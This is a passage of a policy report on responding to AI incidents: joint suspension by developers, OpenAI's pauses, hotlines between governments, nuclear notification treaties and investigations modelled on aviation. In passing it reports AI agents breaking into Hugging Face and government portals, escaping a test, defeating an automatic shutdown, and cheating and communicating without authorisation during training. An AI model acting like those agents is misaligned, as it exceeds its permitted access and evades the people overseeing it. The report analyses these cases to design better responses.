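The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group, and all but one considered it at least a qualified success at preventing a major attack. They credited personal trust, decisions by consensus, small specialist subgroups and the cooperation of ICANN and the registries. They were much harsher about the effort to clean infected computers, which one member called an "absolute failure". At least five million machines remained infected, and nobody publicly identified the malware's author.

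Members also described exhaustion. ICANN (2010) covers a containment period of nearly a year, and many of the people involved had other full-time jobs. Some members thought two or three paid staff could have caught the domains that were missed. One member described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although government money had funded some of the research that decoded the worm.

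This evidence is favourable, but the members were judging their own work. Nobody knows whether the author ever planned a major attack, and the publicity may have scared the author off.

AI companies could fairly easily copy the group's neutral data store, fee waivers and small paid staff. The group's example is weaker evidence about whether rivals will suspend their models, because a developer that suspends its best model gives up its main product, while a registry lost almost no business by blocking a few hundred meaningless domains.

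### Why rivals may not suspend a shared danger

Suppose two developers learn that their models have the same dangerous fault, and that the danger will last as long as either model keeps running. Suspending costs a developer 10. If only one suspends, it loses a further 15 as customers move to its rival, which gains that 15. Each developer also bears an expected harm of *H* unless both suspend. One developer's results are:

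| | The other suspends | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| It suspends | −10 | −25 − *H* |
| It continues | 15 − *H* | −*H* |

If the other developer continues, suspending always makes a developer 25 worse off. If the other suspends, continuing is still better when 15 − *H* is greater than −10, which means when *H* is below 25. There are three ranges:

- **Below 10**, a joint suspension costs each developer more than the harm it avoids, so neither wants one.
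- **Between 10 and 25**, both would gain from a joint suspension, but each does better by continuing whatever the other does. When *H* is 20, they both continue and lose 20 each, although they could have lost only 10.
- **Above 25**, each prefers to suspend if it is sure that the other will. When *H* is 40, joining the suspension costs 10 and continuing alone costs 25.

Trust alone can't solve the problem in the middle range; enforcement or compensation is needed. When *H* is 20, a developer that knows its rival has suspended loses 5 by continuing and 10 by suspending, so it continues. Suspending would become the better choice if the developer faced a fine of more than 5 for continuing, or had to pay the suspended rival more than 5. A fine of more than 25 would make suspending better even if the rival continued.

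In the highest range, the developers mainly need verification. If *q* is the chance that the other developer suspends, suspending is better on average by *q* × (*H* − 25) − (1 − *q*) × 25, or *qH* − 25. When *H* is 40, a developer should suspend only if it is more than 62.5% sure that its rival will too. An outside evaluator or cloud provider could provide that assurance by confirming that the rival's model was offline.

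More rivals make this harder. If a developer had five rivals, each 90% likely to suspend, the chance that all five would do so would be only 59%.

*H* covers only the harm that developers bear. A fault could do 500 in harm to the public and only 8 to each developer, and both developers would then choose to continue. Making developers pay for more of the damage they cause would raise *H*, possibly enough that they would want to suspend.

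More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories thought "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI did slow down alone, at least partly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains what it stopped. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company paused its most capable models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial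 and error, with rewards for success.)

When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run and much of the work on its Astra model were still on hold. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research. Its new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

A second pause followed on 25 September, after the escape five days earlier and the discovery that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

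No rival matched OpenAI's August pause. Days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The pause protected OpenAI even though no rival joined, because the agents had attacked OpenAI's own network. The two-developer example seems to imply that OpenAI would have kept going, but only because it assumes that a lone suspension prevents no harm. One outside expert also told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

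The pause also cost OpenAI less than assumed in the example, because the company kept selling its existing products. It is good evidence that a developer will accept a short, partial pause to fix its own problems, but it leaves open whether one would take a popular model offline for months because of a danger it shares with its rivals.

### Ways to make a suspension hold

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, is an early proposal for how developers could respond together when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The model's developer would pause the relevant work and notify the other developers, who would pause similar work. They would study the capability, add safeguards and resume once they met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or a law.

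In the example, a shared auditor could provide the verification developers need when *H* is above 25, and a law could provide the enforcement they need when *H* is lower. Public pressure would have to be worth more than 5 to each developer when *H* is 20. The first developer to pause also takes a risk, since the others may not follow. The auditor could reduce this risk by collecting everyone's consent before setting one time for all of them to stop.

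**Precommitment** means promising in advance to suspend when a certain condition arises. OpenAI had committed in its safety framework to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company cited this threshold when it explained the August pause. Such promises can therefore influence behaviour. But OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, and a company can weaken its promise when it revises it.

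Mengesha suggests that companies back their promises with bonds, which they would forfeit if they didn't act when their trigger was met. In the example, a bond of just over 5 would be enough when *H* is 20, if each developer trusts the other to suspend. Someone would still have to judge whether the trigger had been met, which is difficult when the evidence is as uncertain as it was for Astra. Mengesha also notes that Anthropic has proposed letting a developer lower its safeguards if a rival passes the same capability threshold without them. This protects the careful developer from losing out, but one careless company could lead everyone to lower their safeguards.

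**Government orders** could work throughout the range above 10 if the penalty were large enough, and could also cover cases where most of the harm falls on the public. They would bind only companies within the government's reach, so a wider suspension would need agreement between states. The US government has shown little interest in using such a power to slow development. Condon reports that President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". Suspending one faulty model would be a much smaller step, and officials could make the order more acceptable by having it expire after a few days unless renewed.

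**Antitrust clearance** would let developers agree on a suspension without fear of a lawsuit. Four of them have already been sued. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging an illegal deal that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei had written that such coordination would need an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

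A waiver for incidents could be much narrower than one for slowing the whole industry. It could cover only a named fault, last for a fixed period, require a government observer on every call, and forbid any discussion of prices or release plans.

**Limits on capability** are the newest proposal. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A score of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how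 much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

A threshold that everyone can see would reduce the uncertainty that discourages cooperation. It would be less useful for containing an incident, because a model well below the threshold can still cause one. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's less secret models.

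Perplexity may also be a poor guide to what an agent can do. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity could push developers to use more reinforcement learning. That would be unfortunate, because OpenAI saw cheating and unauthorised communication increase during a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the Hugging Face model.

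### The case against joint suspension

Some joint suspensions will prove unnecessary. For example, if an *H* of 20 represents a 10% chance that each developer loses 200, nine out of ten suspensions would prevent nothing, although each developer would still be 10 better off on average. The example leaves out customers' losses, so customers might not be better off. If a suspension would harm a hospital or a small business more than it would help everyone else, responders should restrict the faulty feature and leave the rest of the model running.

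Companies could also use safety as an excuse to avoid competing. The subscribers who sued do not object to a company slowing down by itself, and Huamani reports their argument that a competitive market allows for responsibility. That argument is wrong in the example's middle range, where two developers acting separately both continue and both end up worse off. But the subscribers are right to be suspicious of an agreement with no named fault and no end date, especially if the companies alone decide when it ends.

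The hardest objection to a suspension is that it rewards companies that don't join. Axios describes fears among US companies and officials that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, where open-weight models are catching up. This is a serious problem for a general slowdown, which could last for years. In an incident, how serious it is depends on whether the outsider's model has the same fault. If it doesn't, the suspension still removes the danger, though the outsider may win some customers. If it does, the companies that suspend will lose business without removing the danger, and they may do more good by sharing the fix with the outsider and warning the people its model could harm.

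## Coordinating between governments

A company that tries to warn hospitals abroad about a rival's model may not get through to anyone. Governments can reach foreign ministries, police forces and militaries that a company can't. But one government may also mistake another country's runaway agent for a deliberate attack, a danger that companies don't face.

Governments may need to do four different things in an AI incident:

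| Task | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Warn another state | An agent from a US test has entered an Australian government portal | A contact who answers at any hour and a rule on what to report |
| Ask for help | A small country can't get an agent out of its hospital network | A list of available experts, and agreement on who directs and pays them |
| Act together | Several countries cut off machines running a stolen model | Legal powers in each country and one agreed time |
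| Avoid misreading an accident | An agent that nobody sent attacks a navy's network | Fast contact between people whom both militaries believe |

An arrangement that suits one task may be useless for another. Rival governments most need a way to avoid misreading an accident, but they are the least likely to send each other experts. Allies can act together, but a warning may have to reach a country outside any alliance.

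### Chernobyl and the 1986 conventions

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 01:23 on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, contamination on workers' shoes set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km away. Swedish scientists used the wind direction to work out where the radiation had come from, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow about it. Soviet television announced the accident in a few sentences at nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

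The delay mattered because iodine tablets protect the thyroid best when people take them before or soon after exposure. Poland learned of the radiation from its own monitoring stations and started giving out iodine on 29 April. With a warning on the first day, Poland could have had the iodine ready before the cloud arrived.

Governments adopted two treaties on 26 September, five months after the accident. Experts had drafted both in about four weeks at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and inspections. They could work that fast because the agency had published voluntary guidelines on the same subjects in 1984 and 1985.

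**The Convention on Early Notification** applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and matter for safety in another state. The state where the accident happens must then:

1. "forthwith" notify the states that are or may be physically affected, either directly or through the IAEA, and notify the IAEA itself
2. give the time, place and nature of the accident
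3. promptly send what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather, its measurements and the protective steps it has taken or planned
4. update this information, and answer affected states' questions as far as it reasonably can.

Each state also has to name a contact point that is available around the clock.

The Convention on Assistance lets a state ask for help whether or not the accident began on its territory. The state says what it needs, and the states it asks must quickly decide whether they can provide it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the requesting state directs the work inside its borders. The treaty also has rules on costs, legal immunity and liability, so governments don't have to negotiate these during the accident.

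No comparable treaty covers AI incidents. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, Australia had to depend on the company's email.

### Fukushima and the limits of the treaties

The conventions had their hardest test in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japan notified the IAEA, which passed the information on, but the agency later acknowledged that early communication with Japan's official contact point was difficult. Its director general flew to Tokyo a week after the earthquake, and communication improved once the agency stationed liaison officers there.

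Governments that received the same notifications still gave different advice. Japan had evacuated people within 20 km of the plant, but on 16 March the United States told its citizens to stay at least 80 km away. In April, South Korea complained that it had not been notified before the plant's operator released slightly contaminated water into the sea. Japan received most of its foreign help through direct arrangements with other governments, chiefly the United States, rather than through the assistance treaty.

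During the Fukushima accident, the IAEA mainly passed on what Japan told it. Governments later asked the agency to add its own analysis of what might happen next. An AI body would need the same role, because governments that receive raw logs from a developer will interpret them in different ways.

Liaison officers cannot fix another weakness of the treaties, which is that the state responsible for an accident decides whether it matters for another state's safety. The treaties also set no deadline in hours and provide for no inspections or penalties. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear site called Mayak. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no state has ever notified the others of an accident that caused the release. The amounts that reached Europe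 were too small to endanger health there, so the duty to notify may not have applied.

This weakness would be worse for AI. Radiation reaches foreign detectors whether or not a government admits to an accident, and wind patterns show roughly where it came from, but an AI agent's traffic may come from a rented machine in a third country. A government that expects to stay anonymous has less reason to report an incident. A notification treaty for AI would therefore depend heavily on developers being able to identify whose agent was responsible.

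### Do governments answer hotlines?

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed around 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct link the next year. It carried text rather than speech, to give each side time to translate messages and think about replies. Both sides used it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, which let President Lyndon Johnson explain American naval movements to Moscow.

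Other hotlines have done worse:

- In April 2001, a US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan. The US ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who did not answer.
- In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and its defense secretary asked for a call with his counterpart. China refused, saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere.
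- In April 2023, North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine daily calls.

These cases show that some governments use silence to protest or bargain, so a hotline is most likely to fail during a quarrel, when a misreading would be most dangerous. They don't show how often hotlines fail, because refused calls make the news while calls that prevent a crisis may stay secret for decades.

A government can also receive a message and fail to pass it on to the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a nuclear missile. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the crews could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

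Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the US and Chinese governments need to be in the habit of talking to each other. Experience with the Washington–Moscow link supports their argument. Its operators exchange test messages every hour, so each side would quickly notice if the other stopped answering. A weekly exchange about minor AI incidents would test the equipment and also help duty officers learn what an ordinary message from the other side looks like.

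### The US–China channel

The United States and China announced an AI incident channel in September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments:

| | United States, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the regular talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
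| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two texts are similar, and the difference in dates is probably trivial, but the difference in names is odder. According to The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "SI", but China's statement used "AI".

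The definition of an incident matters more, and neither text gives one. US agencies have focused on agents that act without instructions, while China's rules deal mainly with harmful content and security. A Chinese official might therefore use the channel to report that a foreign chatbot was spreading banned political material. The US side would probably dismiss the report, and might take the next one less seriously.

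The public statements also leave out most of what a duty officer would need. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that they don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They also don't specify what a message should contain or how the recipient could check it. Some of these details may exist in private. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an emergency hotline and wanted to discuss protocols covering runaway agents and non-state actors.

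Another concern is where the channel sits in government. Bessent negotiated it with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) places the September talks within the two countries' trade consultations. This gives the channel powerful sponsors who meet often. But trade officials don't run cyber defence or command forces, and a government that walks out of trade talks might stop answering AI alerts too. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two militaries are to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications. Neither side has explained how an AI alert would pass between the two channels.

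An earlier attempt gives some reason for caution. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed.

Before travelling to China, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that it was to cover methods for testing models as well as the alert channel. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

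This understanding is broader than the one from November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new one will work. It also doesn't address the risk of mistaking an accident for an attack, since a human can still order a strike in response.

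There is no public confirmation that the promised round of the AI dialogue took place, or that the incident channel is working. Five days after the leaders met, Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as scheduled for November. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be a natural time to name the contacts.

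Abiri calls the agreement a good first step but notes that incident notices help only after something has gone wrong. He wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. An agreement on that would be more valuable than a hotline, but it would be much harder to reach because, unlike naming two duty officers, it could require either country to slow down.

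### A first message between governments

The two governments could start with a narrow trigger. Each would send a message when it learns that an AI agent from its territory has entered a government, military or essential system in the other country, or has done something there that could look like an attack. The message would cover:

1. its number, the time in UTC and the office sending it
2. what the agent did and which systems it reached
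3. whether any part of the sender's government ordered the action
4. whether the agent is still running, and who is trying to stop it
5. signs that the recipient can check, such as server names and times
6. what the sender asks the recipient to do
7. when the next message will come.

A first message could read, "Message 1, 14:20 UTC, from the US duty office. An AI agent that a private company was testing entered the booking system of a port in Ningbo at 11:05. No US government body ordered this. The agent is still running from the two servers listed below. The company will shut both down at 15:00, and you should see their traffic stop. Please disconnect the booking system and tell your military cyber command about this message. We will write again at 15:30."

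The recipient would acknowledge the message within, say, 15 minutes. Acknowledging it would not mean accepting the sender's account. The sender would ask the recipient to tell the military because of the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident.

A government could also attack a port and use the channel to pass the attack off as an accident. The promise about 15:00 helps the recipient distinguish the two, because the recipient can check whether it is kept, and an attacker would have to give up the attack to keep it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the recipient initially thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. It expects a message like this after 90% of accidents, but also after 30% of attacks, as a cover story. Receiving the message raises the chance of an accident to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. Suppose also that the message comes and the traffic stops on time in 80% of accidents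 and only 5% of attacks. Once the recipient has seen both, the chance of an accident is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.05), or about 94%.

This wouldn't rule out an attacker that had already taken what it wanted. It also depends on the developer being able to stop the agent, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September. A sender that is unsure whether the developer can stop the agent should promise less.

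### What three earlier crises suggest

Governments might cooperate more readily after a disaster than before one. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London research institute Chatham House, examines that possibility through three crises.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers and understood how bank failures spread. The G20 became the main forum for economic coordination, and governments turned the Financial Stability Forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board. Poorer countries suffered too but had little say in the new rules.

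In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Security companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre shared information through informal contacts. Britain then strengthened its national arrangements, but little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready.

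COVID-19 was large and urgent enough to force cooperation, but governments mostly improvised their own responses. They argued about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines, and the WHO could not make them comply.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises mostly give more power to existing bodies and seldom create new ones. They think lasting agreements are most likely when a crisis harms all major powers alike, its cause is clear, experts have recognised authority and institutions already exist. They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance. For example, a US-led draft on refrigerant gases was ready years before governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

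The 1986 conventions are a useful check on the paper's arguments because it mentions Chernobyl only briefly. They support the argument about preparation, since the IAEA and its guidelines already existed. But they count against the idea that governments must suffer equal harm before they cooperate. Chernobyl hurt the Soviet Union and its neighbours far more than the United States, and everyone knew whom to blame, yet governments agreed on two treaties within five months. It probably helped that the treaties required so little, since a state had to share information after an accident but did not have to let anyone inspect its reactors.

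COVID-19 complicates the argument about institutions. The WHO was decades old, and the International Health Regulations already required governments to report outbreaks, but having an institution was not enough. The WHO's authority over its members and their trust in it seem to have mattered more.

WannaCry is weaker evidence for the value of networks than it seems. A lone researcher stopped the spread by registering an internet domain written into the program, and some British hospital organisations shut down their systems because central advice came too late. With only three cases that differ in almost every way, nobody can separate the effect of networks from luck or the nature of the threat.

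The paper also measures success mainly by the rules that followed each crisis. People organising a response care more about how much harm it prevents at the time. The response to the financial crisis does well by the first standard because it led to new capital rules, but those rules came too late for people who had already lost their homes. Preparing draft treaties is sensible, but governments also need a duty officer who can respond at any hour.

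### Grok's images

In early 2026, governments on several continents raised much the same objection to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Users were asking it to undress people in photographs, including children, and it did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

| Date in 2026 | Action |
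|---|---|
| 2 January | India gives X 72 hours to act |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation. X announces that Grok will no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing |
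| 26 January | The European Commission opens formal proceedings |
| 3 February | French investigators search X's offices in Paris |

Although these governments did not need to agree on whether the images were wrong, they set different deadlines, asked for different things and used different laws. X also said it would block some images only where they were illegal. This left a woman in Malaysia unprotected from a user in a country with weaker laws, who could make the image there and send it anywhere.

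Separate action had advantages. Indonesia acted 16 days before the Commission opened its proceedings, and a joint decision would probably have taken as long as the slowest government needed. X changed the product within two weeks of India's demand, but it was under pressure from many sources, so it's hard to say which government's action prompted the change, or whether bad publicity alone would have been enough.

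The regulators could have coordinated modestly without losing time. They lacked a shared test of whether X had fixed the problem, so they could have agreed on one set of test prompts, run them on the same day in each country and published where Grok still complied. They could also have sent X a single request to preserve evidence. Each would have kept its own power to block or fine. A hotline would have added little, since everyone could already see the images and governments knew how to contact X.

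### Five designs and their advocates

**A UN mechanism** would be open to every country. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, and OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar for superintelligence. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest the smaller step of having the UN's technology office write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. One central contact list would also be far simpler than separate channels between every pair of the UN's 193 members. But Wilkinson and colleagues describe UN consensus as slow and liable to settle on the weakest text. The UN also has little technical capacity and a shrinking budget.

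**A network of national AI institutes** would connect people who can read a developer's logs. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give these institutes formal duties in a crisis, because they already test models together and have agreements with developers. Their reach is limited, since China was not among the ten members that founded the international network in 2024. An institute can also be involved in the incident itself, as Britain's was when Mythos 5 misbehaved during a test the institute was running. In such a case, another member should lead the response.

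**Small groups of states** can move faster than large ones. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whom Wilkinson and colleagues cite, argues that coalitions built on shared capabilities may be stronger than those built on shared values. His example is Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with technology supply chains. A group that includes the main chip and cloud countries could cut off computing power in many places at once. But a rival outside the group might see the joint shutdown as a hostile act, and the group couldn't reassure it.

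Bessent is the most prominent advocate of bilateral channels, such as the one between the US and China. These channels are well suited to reducing the risk that one government misreads the other, because the two can agree on contacts without involving anyone else. They don't help other countries that an AI agent may have reached.

**Extending existing bodies** avoids the need to create a new one. The Financial Stability Board already has crisis arrangements that could cover an AI-driven market failure, and national cyber response teams exchange warnings about intrusions. This works when an incident falls within one body's field. An AI agent that breaks into a bank, a hospital and a ministry on the same afternoon would involve several bodies, which would have the same trouble at the boundaries between their fields as the UN's relief clusters.

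These designs compete for money and attention, but they mostly do different jobs. The contact list would be a sensible place to start, because all the other designs need one. The UN or its telecommunications agency, the International Telecommunication Union, could keep the list without being given any power to judge incidents. Two rival governments could add a private channel, and the institutes could supply the analysis. Small groups of governments would still handle joint shutdowns, which depend on trust and legal powers that a worldwide body is unlikely to get soon.

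### Secrecy, rivals and states without AI companies

A government may know about an incident only through spying, and a warning could reveal how it found out. Even so, governments sometimes warn even their rivals. In March 2024, the United States told Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow, without giving away its source, and the US embassy there published a warning about concerts. Vladimir Putin dismissed such warnings as blackmail. Two weeks after the embassy's notice, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall. Russia's distrust was a harder problem than protecting the source, and regular contact between governments might reduce such distrust.

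A warning could also help a rival by revealing that a company has an unusually capable agent, or which flaw the agent used to escape. Wilkinson and colleagues note that China can't accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, and the United States has its own secrets to protect. The two countries are also still fighting over chips, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A first message can avoid most of this risk by describing what the agent did in the recipient's systems, which the recipient could discover anyway. It doesn't need to include the model's design, the test it came from or an unpatched flaw. If the recipient can be safe only by learning about the flaw, the sender has to choose between keeping it secret and protecting the recipient. When the agent is inside a hospital or a nuclear command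 network, secrecy is probably more dangerous than disclosure.

Countries without large AI companies have the strongest complaint, because they can suffer an incident without having any say in the response, as poorer countries did after the financial crisis. A US–China channel would give Kenya no right to be told that an American or Chinese AI agent was in its hospitals. The Early Notification Convention is better because it requires warnings to any member state that may be affected, even if it has no reactor. An AI agreement could copy this wording and let affected states ask the developer's government questions.

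A government's right to be warned is of little use unless someone is on duty to receive the warning. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each, or about five once leave is included. That is a lot for a small country that may receive one serious alert a year. Ten neighbouring countries could share a regional desk, each funding half a post, provided that its staff had a current phone number for someone in each country who could disconnect a network.

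## Investigating together and rehearsing the next response

After responders have stopped an agent and warned the people it affected, they still need to find out why the incident happened. A joint investigation combines the records that the developer, the victim and their suppliers hold separately. Its findings are useful only if someone turns them into a plan and checks that the plan works.

### Terms to settle before an incident

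Like the investigator's appointment, the main terms of an investigation belong in a law or in a contract signed beforehand.

Each party copies its logs as soon as it joins the response. It then runs each file through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and gives the codes to a neutral third party. Each party can keep its files until investigators need them. Investigators can't use the codes to detect changes made before the copy, so developers also need logs that their AI agents can't write to.

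Investigators should be able to choose which data they see, request more later, and interview staff without a manager in the room. They need the same access to the victim and the suppliers, or they will see the incident only from the developer's side.

Each party may redact only its own information from the report, and only for agreed reasons, such as protecting personal data or details of an unpatched flaw. Each redaction is marked, with a note on whether a conclusion depends on it. A neutral referee settles disputes.

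**Blame.** The investigators explain what failed and how to prevent it. Regulators and courts decide separately who broke the law or owes compensation.

The parties set one date for publishing a short factual report and another for publishing the full one. A company can comment on a draft but can't delay or block publication.

**Recommendations.** Each one names a recipient, who must reply by a deadline. Someone outside the company then checks that the fix works.

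### How aviation investigates accidents

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has long run joint investigations. It leads each one and invites organisations with useful technical knowledge, such as the airline, the aircraft's maker and the pilots' union, to join as parties. The aviation regulator has a right to take part. Lawyers and insurers can't represent a party.

The parties' engineers work alongside NTSB staff in groups that each study one subject, such as the engines. They help establish the facts and may propose conclusions, but the board alone decides the probable cause. The board can punish a party that breaks the rules. In June 2024, Boeing gave journalists non-public details about a panel that had blown off a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the board cut off Boeing's access to the NTSB's investigative information.

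US law bars the board's reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue and use the underlying facts. The board can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations. However, the transportation secretary must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department, and the board publishes whether it finds each response acceptable.

Researchers at RAND warned in 1999 that, under the party system, parties facing large lawsuits have a reason to steer the investigation, and they wanted the board to use more independent experts. The problem would be worse in AI, where the developer under investigation may employ most of the people who understand the model.

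The system would have made OpenAI, Hugging Face, JFrog and Modal parties to an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, under an independent lead. Hugging Face could then have questioned OpenAI's engineers about the warnings in May and June.

### Confidential reports of near-misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

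The regulator set up a reporting scheme the next year, and NASA took it over in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, whose staff remove the names before sharing the lessons. A person who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

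The most useful feature for AI is that individuals can report without asking their employer. An engineer who disagreed with the decision to let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June could have told a neutral body that day. GovAI's proposals, by contrast, would make developers responsible for reporting near misses.

Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation, because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft but only a few companies train frontier models. A detailed account could identify the company and perhaps the engineer. The neutral body might have to combine several reports before publishing anything, which would delay its warnings. It also could not estimate how common a problem is from voluntary reports, because nobody knows how many people stay silent.

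### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government tried to use aviation's approach in cybersecurity. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, with members from government and industry. It completed three reviews, which covered a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, the hacking group Lapsus$, and a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service by hackers linked to China.

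The Microsoft review shows that outside questions can push a company to correct its public account of an incident. Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers got a crucial signing key, then realised it lacked evidence for it. It corrected the statement in March 2024, after the review board had repeatedly asked about it. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticised the company's security culture.

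The board was much weaker than the NTSB. It had no power to compel evidence, and its members had other jobs. Some worked for competitors of the companies it might review, though members with a conflict could step aside. The board also never reviewed the SolarWinds hack, the first case the president's order assigned to it.

In January 2025, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's. The department said it wanted to stop the misuse of resources and concentrate on national security. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telephone companies, and never finished. Democratic senators asked for the board's return later that year, but no successor appears to have taken up its work.

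A body that one official can dismiss mid-investigation can't promise companies or victims a result. A board that investigates AI incidents would need members with fixed terms, its own staff and a legal right to evidence. Without such a board, outside investigators have depended on developers to invite them.

### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

On 29 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI and Hugging Face made the link, OpenAI agreed to let the three investigators from METR and Redwood Research examine the attack. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

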